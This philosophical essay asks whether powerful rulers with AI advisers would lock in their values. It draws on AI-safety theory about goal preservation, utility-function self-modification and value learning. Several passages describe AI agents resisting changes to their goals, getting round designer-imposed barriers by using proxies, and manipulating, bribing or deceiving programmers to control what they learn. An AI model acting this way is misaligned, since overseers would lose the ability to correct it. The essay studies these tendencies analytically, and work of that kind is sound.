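# Would Rulers Choose Forms of Reflection That Protect Their Current Values?

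## The question and the ideas it rests on

Goal preservation, also called goal-content integrity, means acting so that one's future self or successors keep one's present final goals. AI theorists have argued since the late 2000s that almost any goal-directed agent has a reason to do this. It is less clear whether the argument applies to human rulers. The question would matter in practice for any government with lasting power and capable AI advisers, because such a government could decide in advance how anyone, including itself, may examine its values.

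Suppose no rival at home or abroad can remove a ruler from power, and her AI adviser knows more history, economics and theology than any minister. Her regime was founded on the commitment that everyone grows up in the state faith and nobody may leave it. She believes in this for its own sake, whether or not it helps keep public order. Now she has to give the adviser its instructions. May it argue to her in private that people should be free to leave? If it persuades her, can she change the rule alone, or must someone else agree first?

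Both questions concern her current values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake when she chooses. Her answers make up a reflection procedure: the rules on who advises her, what the advisers may question, and who approves a change. The chooser could also be a ruling group, the small set of people whose agreement decides how power is used. Its members would then have to settle these rules among themselves.

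### Goals, drift and correction

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it leads to something else. A father who takes a night job to pay for his daughter's treatment wants her to get well for her own sake, and would quit the job if the treatment became free. The faith is a final goal for the ruler, and the schools that teach it are instrumental. If the adviser shows her that the schools put children off religion, she will replace them without feeling any loss.

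Goal preservation concerns final goals only. For example, a woman of twenty-five gives away a tenth of her salary and has watched older colleagues become less generous. She preserves her goal by signing a public pledge to keep giving. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent now works against its old goal, which is worse than failing at it.

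Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. For example, savings help both someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to open a bakery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and discussed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Goal preservation is on the list because an agent that still has a goal later is more likely to act on it.

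People's values still change. Value drift is a change that the earlier self would reject even after hearing what caused it. For example, a doctor might open a clinic for the poor, spend twenty years among rich friends and end up caring mostly about her house. Her younger self would be dismayed to hear the whole story. A correction is a change that the earlier self would accept as the removal of an error. For example, someone who despises the people across the river because he believes they committed a massacre might stop despising them when he learns that it never happened.

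Some changes in values are neither drift nor correction. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person who may not even like children in general decides to have a child and expects to come to value that child for its own sake. The change is not drift, because the future parent welcomes it, and it is not a correction, because the parent has made no mistake. Similarly, the ruler could look forward to growing more merciful without thinking her present severity wrong.

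Bostrom also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about one's values. People often seem happy to let their values drift, and he suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what those values are. If the adviser's arguments only teach the ruler what she has wanted all along, she should listen, because information never has negative value in formal models of decision. Bostrom notes this result but adds that the models assume, often wrongly, that knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself and that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. Listening is risky if the arguments can replace what she wants, and she may not be able to tell beforehand which they will do.

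### What someone would want on reflection

Calling a change a correction presupposes a standard of error. One possible standard is a person's idealized values, meaning what that person would want with more knowledge and more thought. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

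Other cases require more than supplying a missing fact. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. A person's current values can therefore include a wish to have different ones, and a procedure that preserved everything in Fred's mind would preserve the hatred he wants to lose.

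Yudkowsky graded these extrapolations by their distance from the present self. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect. At long distance, his present self would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought human helpers should accept Fred's disagreement if he had heard the argument and still disagreed. He did not think the same limit should bind a superhuman AI.

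The proposal was for such an AI to start from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. It would act where humankind's extrapolated wishes agree. One clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets people's own views about reflection help determine how the reflection goes. This is less attractive when applied to the ruler, who could claim that she wants her own values extrapolated without any mention of leaving the faith.

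Programmers also have to write the first version of the reflection procedure, and Yudkowsky accepted that different first versions might lead to different final results, even though each can rewrite itself. He wanted the wishes of all humankind to count because he thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. A ruler who designs her own reflection procedure has the same influence over where it starts, but she need not share his view that designers deserve no extra say.

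### Lock-in and recipes for change

Her choice matters far more if its effects last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in by comparing the outlook before and after some moment. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. The term applies to conditions that last at least millions of years. Likelihood here means how likely an extremely well-informed observer would judge something to be after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course.

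An older definition, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, describes lock-in as key features becoming almost impossible to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can shape the very long run, gives a good reason to avoid that definition. In some of the central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change their views and remake society but never do.

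The newer definition has a drawback, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit. It covers both a rash decision to fix one person's first guess at a good society and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it remains open to doing so. An observer who sees that a regime's values have stopped changing therefore cannot infer that anyone stopped them. There may not even be a particular moment when the values became fixed, because a group that was reluctant to fix its values could reflect for centuries, grow steadily surer of them, and become very unlikely to change them much.

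A ruler can also lock in a way of reflecting and leave its conclusions open. Forethought counts among persistent values those "that contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also expect some groups to want stability for the sake of reflection. Because these groups are unsure what the far future should look like, they would fix only the conditions under which later people deliberate and leave the answer to them. The ruler's procedure for reflection could therefore outlast her, whether or not her rule about leaving the faith does.

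### Frozen, guarded and open procedures

Freezing values means allowing no further revision of certain values. The adviser may then help the ruler teach the faith better, but it may not ask whether people should be free to leave. If technology allowed, she could freeze these values in her own mind as well as in her government's policy. Forethought gives a similar example of a self-protective preference, in which someone wants to obey a favoured religious teacher and also wants to keep having that preference. A ban on one topic tends to spread, because arguments about neighbouring topics (the worth of insincere belief, the rights of children) lead back to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme case in which an institution prevents all reasoning that could plausibly lead to drift and so halts progress in philosophy.

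Under guarded reflection, the adviser can argue and the ruler can change her mind, but a change takes effect only if it passes a fixed test. Suppose the test is approval by a detailed record of the ruler as she is today, perhaps an AI model of her that evaluates the case for the change. If scholars discover that the scripture forbidding departure is a later forgery, the record may well approve the reform, as Fred would once he saw inside the boxes. A slow change of heart after ten years of reading would be less likely to pass, because the record predates that reading. Much therefore depends on how long the record can study before it decides.

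Some safeguards do not protect the commitment. For example, a test that checks only for lies or hidden evidence from the adviser would not block an honest argument against the rule.

Under open reflection the ruler may revise any value, and no earlier commitment has a veto. If the adviser persuades her that forced belief is worthless, she can let people leave the faith next month. A skilled manipulator could change her values in the same way. Guarded reflection is meant to prevent this by giving her earlier self a veto, but that veto is hard to remove. Yudkowsky noticed this problem in a different setting, when he argued that a starting procedure should contain no one-way steps. He observed that a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to abolish if people must compromise on how to abolish it. Similarly, the ruler can switch from open to guarded reflection whenever she likes, but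 she can switch back only if the recorded values of her earlier self permit it.

Freezing values is a value-preserving procedure, and so is guarded reflection if its test favours current commitments. The dispute is over whether rulers would choose such a procedure.

### Three motives for the same choice

The ruler might forbid the adviser to question the faith for different reasons, and her order would be the same in each case. She may want to preserve the value, knowing that she would not enforce it if her values changed. She may want to keep power, if people obey her as the faith's guardian. Or she may be confident that the faith is true and see no point in an inquiry whose answer she already has.

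Her conduct towards rivals is weak evidence of her motives. As Forethought points out, continued power helps someone protect and promote whatever they value, so a ruler who cares only about the faith will also fight to stay in office. The opening case removes that motive by making her power secure. When a ruler's power is not secure, an observer needs situations in which the motives would lead to different actions.

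| What the ruler faces | If she wants to preserve the value | If she wants to keep power | If she is confident the value is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reform of the faith that would strengthen her rule | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| A devout successor, who will keep the rule if she steps down | Can accept | Refuses | Can accept |
| Private debate with the adviser, with no effect on her position | Refuses, or insists on a guard | Has no objection | Has no objection if it costs little |
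| A trusted forecast that honest reflection would change her mind | Tightens the guard | Asks whether the change would endanger her | Looks at the question again |

The forecast is the clearest way to distinguish a ruler who wants to preserve a value from one who is merely confident in it, since both would treat reforms and successors the same way. Suppose the adviser reports that in nine of ten careful simulations the ruler, better informed and not deceived by anyone, gives up the rule. A merely confident ruler learns that her confidence was probably misplaced, while one who wants the value kept whatever reflection would show learns how much she stands to lose by reflecting.

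Even this observation can fail. A confident ruler may conclude that the simulations are corrupt because she thinks nobody who understood the faith would abandon it. If she would dismiss any such forecast this way, however good the evidence that it was produced honestly, her confidence protects the value, and she will behave like someone who set out to preserve it.

A ruler can also go unchallenged without having any of these motives. Forethought allows that a dictator might later cede power or reflect at length, but expects extensive reflection to become less likely under dictatorship. Moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to justify one's views, and a dictator need never meet an opposing view. The founding commitment would then stay in place for decades through neglect, although nobody had decided to protect it. Offering the ruler the private debate would reveal this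 neglect, because a ruler who had merely never heard the other side would have no reason to decline.

No past ruler had an adviser who could supply the forecast, so the evidence from historical cases has to come from rougher signs, such as whether a ruler compromised doctrine to stay in power or gave up power to protect doctrine.

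## The theoretical case that agents preserve their goals

AI theorists developed the case for goal preservation with artificial agents in mind. These agents are simpler than any ruler because each has definite final goals and picks whatever action serves them best. If even these agents don't always preserve their goals, the theory alone is not enough to predict what a ruler would do, though it can still show which features of an agent the prediction depends on.

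### The argument in steps

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the bolder claim. He argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Bostrom claimed only that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, and he expected many agents to act on it. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

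1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It chooses the action that it expects to do most for the final goals it has when it chooses.
3. What it does later will depend on the final goals it has later.
4. It is therefore more likely to work for its present goal later if it still has that goal.
5. So its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the loss of that goal.
6. It will act on this reason unless something outweighs it.

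The ruler expects to still be giving orders in twenty years. If she no longer cares about the faith by then, her orders will not serve it. She therefore has a reason today to avoid a private debate that might end her devotion. This reasoning does not depend on whether the faith is true, and it would apply equally to a ruler devoted to abolishing it.

Step 2 needs some defence, because many agents do not have consistent goals. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, using up time and fuel, and end up no better off by her own standards. Competitors can exploit flaws like this one. An AI system able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws in advance and remove them, and Omohundro concluded that it would end up acting as if it maximised a single utility function. It would also have reason to write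 that function out clearly, because later versions will make their own modifications and need a record of which goal to serve.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro called the utility function the most precious part of a system. He also said a rational system would protect its data by keeping spare copies in different places, checking them for errors, guarding against intruders and watching for deception. A ruler could protect a founding creed in much the same way.

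However, barriers alone do not stop an agent from changing itself. Omohundro considered designers who try to stop an AI system from improving itself by giving it a revulsion against changing its own code. He expected the system to look for a way round the revulsion, perhaps by building a proxy to run the altered computations. Similarly, a ruler who is revolted by heresy can have a deputy read it for her. A ban on heresy protects her faith only as long as her goals give her no strong reason to get round the ban.

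### When changing a goal serves the goal

Bostrom listed several situations in which an agent may do best by changing its final goals, including some that involve other agents. Suppose a neighbouring state refuses to sign a treaty with a ruler because it expects her to break her word as soon as doing so benefits her. She could make keeping promises a final goal and let the neighbour verify the change. Others may also have preferences about her goals, and she may gain by changing her goals to satisfy those preferences or, if the others are enemies, to frustrate them.

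Omohundro credited the researcher Carl Shulman with a harsher example. An agent in a conflict can add to its utility function a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and then reveal the change. The threat deters because the agent really wants to carry it out. If the danger passes, the agent still wants revenge for its own sake, and step 5 gives it a reason to keep that desire.

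An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. It has to change some of its motives to achieve that goal. Bostrom and Omohundro also note that an agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. Omohundro thought this was unlikely to matter much.

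Bostrom adds two more cases in footnotes. First, an agent may have to restate a goal when its picture of the world changes. For example, a king sworn to keep his subjects' humours in balance would have to restate his goal once his physicians stopped believing in humours. Second, an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt a goal of helping them, because its doing so suggests that they will help it. Bostrom notes that the agent could get the same result without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had the new one.

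In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow describes Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent who can achieve her goal only by giving it up. She wants to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible, but pressing either button makes her want only to press the other one. If she always presses the button she currently wants to press, she presses the left one five times in ten turns, whereas if she keeps her goal by touching neither, she never presses the left one.

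Every agent in these cases judges the change by the goals it has before the change, as step 2 requires. In most cases, the agent loses something by altering its goal but gains more in exchange, so the argument fails at step 6. The same could happen to the ruler. If foreign scholars would teach in her schools only after she had held an honest debate, the faith might gain enough from their teaching to justify some risk to her own belief.

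### Whose goals judge the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument mathematically and found that it depends heavily on step 2. In their model, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Any action may also replace the agent's utility function, and the new function then guides its later actions. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where each u is the utility at one time step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

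In their example, an AI system plays chess through a text interface, and its goal is to win. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the system is about to play ten games and gives them equal weight. It predicts that it will win six if it keeps its present goal. If it types the command, it will no longer try to win, and it will lose all ten.

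Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Such an agent types the command because it expects a score of 10 under its new utility function, which awards full marks for every game, and only 6 if it keeps its goal.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that changing its goal will change how it plays. It expects six wins whether or not it types the command, so it may type it by accident.

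A realistic agent also judges the change by its present utility function, and it foresees how it would play afterward. It compares six wins with none and does not use the command.

| Agent | Score it expects if it keeps its goal | Score it expects if it changes its goal | What it does | Games it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 0 |
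| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the realistic agent's choice holds beyond this example. If such an agent starts with the best available policy (its rule for picking actions), every later policy it adopts will do equally well by its original utility function. Suppose it were about to adopt a policy that would do worse in some position that might arise. Keeping its original policy would have a higher expected score, so it would keep that policy instead. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

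"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" calls the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological, because the agent maximises the same quantity used to measure its performance. The proof also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor the world's response depends on the changes the agent makes to itself. That assumption excludes Bostrom's main exceptions to goal preservation. If an agent wants to become compassionate, its utility depends on its own goals, and if a neighbour inspects a ruler's goals before signing a treaty, the world's response depends on those goals.

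To preserve its goals, an agent must also know which of its actions will change them. This is clear when a chess program types a command to reset its utility function, but a ruler who spends ten years reading theology for pleasure may not realize that the reading will change her goals. She would then be closer to the ignorant agent, even though she cares about the faith as much as any realistic agent cares about its goal.

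The result covers only changes in goals. A realistic agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. Similarly, a ruler could remain fully committed to the goal of a devout country and still appoint officials who falsely assure her that everyone is devout.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Suppose the ruler is devoted to the faith on Monday and drops it on Tuesday. On Monday she does everything the faith then requires of her, and from Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so at no time does she fail to take the means to a goal she has.

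One reply is that dropping a goal often takes an earlier act. Suppose that on Monday evening the ruler, still devout, signs an order admitting a sceptic to her study, knowing that the sceptic will convert her by morning. When she signs, she still has her goal and expects her act to defeat it. A realistic agent would refuse to sign for the same reason it would refuse to type the chess command. This reply does not cover a goal that lapses on its own, or one that she gives up at the moment she signs.

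Whether she makes a mistake in that last case depends on what instrumental rationality requires. It might require her to take the means to whatever goals she has, or it might only forbid having a goal while neglecting the means. She can meet the second, weaker requirement by giving up the goal. Under that requirement, being devout on Monday gives her no special reason to remain devout on Tuesday.

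Another reply is that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts behaviour, and a prediction can be correct even if nothing obliges the agent to behave that way. An agent that always picks the action that scores best by its present utility function will keep that function in the chess example, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. Only something outside this calculation, such as damage, manipulation or an unforeseen change, would make it drop the goal. For a perfectly consistent maximiser, such causes may be rare. The timing problem is a stronger objection to inferring from a ruler's rationality alone that she will protect her values.

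Southan, Ward and Semler concede that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, though not required, which is close to Bostrom's claim in step 5. The two positions differ over a ruler who hears the adviser out and abandons the faith. If preservation is only useful, she may have given up something her former goal gave her reason to keep, but she has not necessarily reasoned badly.

### How often random goals favour preservation

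Gallow asks how likely an agent is to preserve its goals if nobody knows what those goals are. He represents the desires of an agent, Sia, by randomly assigning each possible outcome a number that measures how well it satisfies her. Every outcome's number has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it. Knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes another.

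In his simplest example, Sia will get prize A or prize B, but first she must decide whether to change her desires. If she changes them, her new desires will make her take A. Suppose at first that she cares only about which prize she gets. Then she never has a reason to change her desires, and half the time she has a reason not to, because she prefers B and the change would leave her with the prize she now likes less. The rest of the time she already prefers A, so the change makes no difference to her.

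Gallow then lets her care about the change itself, so she can value getting A with her old desires differently from getting A with new ones. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever she prefers of A and B, whereas changing them gets her only A with new desires. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. With ten prizes instead of two, she keeps them ten times out of eleven.

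These figures describe one kind of decision. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so he cannot say how often random desires would favour preservation overall, though he expects the same mechanism to operate in many other cases. He also warns that an option can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. In a one-off choice among n acts that each lead to different outcomes, the probability that random desires favour any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts that is at least 25%, so even an act less likely than its rivals can be fairly likely.

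An agent may also decline to pursue something useful because it would have to give up something it values more. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, the ruler may find that protecting her values would mean giving up too much, since a law against every argument that might weaken the faith could close half the university.

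Gallow found two other biases that could affect how she reflects. The first is a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. The value of the certain act is a single random number, which is more likely to be very high or very low than the average of four random numbers. The certain act is therefore more often the best of a set, and also more often the worst. In one of his examples, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

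Gallow remarks that an agent that enhances its own intelligence seems to leave more to chance, because it does not know what it will choose afterwards. Open reflection is similar, so the bias against leaving things to chance would count slightly against it.

The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If someone offers Sia a different prize each day and the game ends when she accepts one, she will probably decline the first, since she is comparing it with the best of all the others. This bias may not count against freezing values, even though freezing them rules out some later choices, because Sia judges the later prizes by her present desires. Likewise, a later choice is worth less to a ruler now if they would make it by different standards after their values changed.

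Random desires are a poor description of a ruler. Gallow uses them to represent complete ignorance about an artificial mind, but we know a good deal from history about what rulers tend to want. If many rulers want to be wise or just, and do not think they already are, Bostrom's exception for goals about one's own goals would apply to them far more often than to Sia.

### Agents that are still learning what to value

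The agents discussed so far have had settled goals. Everitt and colleagues note a problem with building a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns. Later changes look like losses according to its initial utility function, so the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this conflict in agents that divide their confidence among several utility functions and adjust it as evidence arrives. These agents must begin with some values, because without any they would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Their initial values therefore influence which values they later acquire.

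His example borrows a joke from the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what matters. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which matters. Their answer will settle the question for it. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, because they have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while one cake has an expected value of 0.5.

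Suppose the agent scores every outcome by these present, divided values. If it asks, it has an even chance of ending up baking a cake, which it now values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. It expects 1.5 if it does not ask, so it stays silent. Asking scores lower because the agent's later self might act wholeheartedly on a view that the agent only half accepts today.

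Armstrong's first fix is to score each future by the values the agent would have in that future. A cake is worth a full 1 to an agent that has learned that cakes are good, and three deaths are worth a full 3 to one that has learned that deaths are good. Asking therefore scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

The repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmers will say cakes matter, but its values stay evenly divided between cakes and deaths until it hears them say so. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, and silence leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability in human affairs. If the options were instead three cakes or one death, the agent would give up some utility to hear the answer.

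Something has gone wrong with the agent's confidence here, since a person who is sure what tomorrow's reliable test will show already believes the result today. Armstrong extends this rule about evidence to values and calls the extension "conservation of expected ethics". For any action a and any utility function u, the probability that the agent expects to assign to u after doing a must equal the probability it assigns now:

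E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

Asking may move the agent's credence that cakes matter from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely. An agent that knows the programmers will say "cake" must already be certain that cakes matter, so it gains nothing by not asking.

Armstrong found that even this condition is too weak. An agent might be evenly split on whether it should make cakes or something else. It can make either three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier one, which have a 0.5 chance of being the right thing to make, so it expects a value of 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source is about to announce that the right thing to make is whichever is harder. If it hears the announcement, it will make only one item, worth 1, so it avoids the source. The condition doesn't rule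 this out, because the agent's expected confidence in cakes stays at 0.5 throughout. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact. He adds that it is unclear how to build such an agent, and that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong's model is the closest of these to someone choosing a reflection procedure. Suppose the ruler has begun to doubt and now gives equal weight to keeping people in the faith and to letting them leave. With her existing schools and laws, she can keep three provinces devout for every one in which she could arrange for people to leave safely. She predicts that the adviser would convince her that people should be free. By her present, divided standards, she does better to postpone the debate, because she values both aims equally but can achieve more for the faith than for freedom.

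A ruler can protect her current values without refusing debate outright. Armstrong lists ways an agent that learns by asking questions could get the answers it wants. It could choose which people to ask which questions, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous wording, or pick hypothetical cases for the reactions they provoke. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the people it asks, or take over the channel and send itself the answers. A ruler who sets the terms of an inquiry can do all of this, and the inquiry would look like open reflection even though her current values had shaped the result.

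Under Armstrong's remedy, the agent scores the future by its future values, as the hedonistic chess player does. The chess player gains by choosing a utility function that is easy to satisfy, but Armstrong's agent cannot gain this way if it meets his full condition, because nothing it does can shift the conclusions it expects to reach.

Armstrong could not say how to build that agent, so he also described a cruder one that is indifferent to whether its values change. Suppose it expects a score of 6 from its present goal if it keeps that goal, and a score of 10 from a new goal after a change. When the goal changes, its designers' formula subtracts 10 and adds 6, so the agent expects 6 whether or not the change happens. If the new goal promised only 2, the formula would subtract 2 and add 6, and the agent would still expect 6. It therefore has no motive to hasten or prevent the change, and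 it fully pursues whichever goal it currently has.

Because of this indifference, the agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Armstrong also mentions an objection that the agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might create subordinate agents without such machinery. A ruler who was indifferent in this way would let a council of scholars revise her values, but she would have no reason to keep paying the scholars.

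## Whether the argument carries over to human beings

The agents in these models know their goals, or can at least list the possible goals and give each one a probability. Few people could do either, and Bostrom suggested that this may be why people so often let their values drift. If he is right, people still have a reason to protect their final goals, but they often cannot tell which changes would threaten them.

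Suppose the ruler writes down what she cares about now, so that she can check later changes against the record. She writes that everyone should grow up in the faith. Her adviser asks whether she would rather have ten million sincere believers or twenty million people who attend services and pretend, and she has never thought about it. If she decides in ten years that pretence is worthless, she may have changed a value, or she may only have worked out what it was. She cannot tell which from the record, because she had no view on the question when she wrote it.

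Human goals can also conflict, and Bostrom notes that some people might want to change a few of their goals for that reason. A ruler who wants the faith to be both universal and freely held will have to weaken one of these wishes if she learns that some free people always leave. Goal preservation does not help her choose between them, since she has both goals now.

People who willingly change their goals may still be serving an older goal. Bostrom offers two explanations of why people choose to become parents although they expect parenthood to change what they want. They may want to be someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept the new goals that come with them. Similarly, a ruler who wants above all to be a just lawgiver might accept a change in her theology if justice seemed to require it.

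Other desires need no protection because they are conditional on their own persistence, as Parfit (1984) described in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit also imagined working for fifty years to save Venice and wanting the city to survive even if he later stopped caring about it. Only an unconditional desire like this one gives a person a reason to guard against losing it. The ruler therefore has a reason to protect her commitment to the faith, which is unconditional, but may have none to protect her love of falconry.

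Even an unconditional desire can carry little weight after a person loses it. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, regardless of what he might want later. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. He said most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems now. So anyone who wants their future self to act on a present desire has to arrange this before the desire fades.

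### Wanting the faith and wanting what is good

A person can want what she now values, or she can want whatever is in fact good and believe that her present values have identified it. For example, two rulers could enforce the same rule, one because she wants her people to keep the faith, and the other because she wants them to have whatever is in fact good and thinks that is the faith.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between desire-based and value-based theories of what people have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button would start it. On a desire-based theory, he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, his ends give him reasons only if they have some worth apart from his wanting them, so he presumably has no reason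 to press it.

If the second ruler learns that the faith is worthless, she has no reason to keep it, because her final goal is to promote the good. An honest change of mind about what is good leaves that goal intact. She does have a reason to guard against becoming cruel or vain, since she might then stop caring about the good at all. The first ruler, by contrast, has a clear motive to preserve the faith itself, whatever reason a future self might have for giving it up.

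In practice the second ruler will also favour her present values. In an example Parfit discusses from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards both sets of values as mere preferences, he should make sure he can still become respectable later. But if he thinks values can be better or worse justified, Parfit argues, he must give priority to the ones he now accepts, much as nobody can honestly say that something is true but he doesn't believe it.

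A ruler might expect to grow wiser, which seems a reason to give her later values more weight. Parfit replies that if she can predict a particular change and thinks it will be better justified, she has in effect already changed her mind. Armstrong's rule for learning agents has the same consequence. Her expectation of growing wiser can therefore support open reflection only where she cannot yet predict what she will conclude.

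A ruler who wants only what is good might instead expect her judgement to get worse. Parfit notes that people commonly lose their ideals, and that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. A ruler who expected this decline in herself would have a motive to protect her present values. Unlike the first ruler's motive, hers would depend on a forecast about her own mind, and evidence that her judgement was holding up would remove it.

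Parfit asks why anyone should assume that she is more likely to be right now than at other times. If the second ruler is humble about her present views for this reason, she should also question trusting herself over other people who are just as likely to be right, including subjects who want to leave the faith. She might not want to go that far. Parfit was torn, because it also seemed absurd to tell someone not to value more what she values more.

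### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Parfit's best-known example of someone guarding against value drift is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and he tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

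He reasons as the argument for goal preservation says an agent should. He uses a form of guarded reflection, with his wife as the guard, but her promise to refuse almost freezes the decision. He expects age and comfort to corrupt him, so he does not ask her to consider why he has changed his mind. If he learned at forty-five that the peasants were in debt and that their creditors would seize the land within a month, his younger self would probably have wanted to revoke the document too. Her promise would block this correction as well as the drift he feared.

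It is unclear whether the older man can release his wife from her promise. If someone asks a friend to promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them, his later begging does not release the friend, because addiction clouds his judgement. Most people think someone whose judgement is clear can always release others from promises made to him. Parfit compares the case to that of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

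Parfit thinks the wife can consistently refuse only if she regards the young man as an earlier self who no longer exists and so cannot release her from her promise. He finds this natural because he thinks what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory and lasting intentions, which weakens over time.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the example breaks Parfit's own rules. Parfit says it is plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance. Twenty years may also have changed the wife so much that her promise no longer binds her. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and projects, so he may still have some right to release her. Beck adds that if the change in him is like a death, the woman is his widow, but the document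 requires his wife's consent.

These objections concern whether the young man has a right to bind his older self, but they would not stop him from wanting to. The ruler's difficulty is more practical. She is in the general's position because her officials will normally obey her latest order. To bind her later self as the young man did, she needs someone who can refuse her and whose own loyalties will last for decades.

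### Choices that change the chooser

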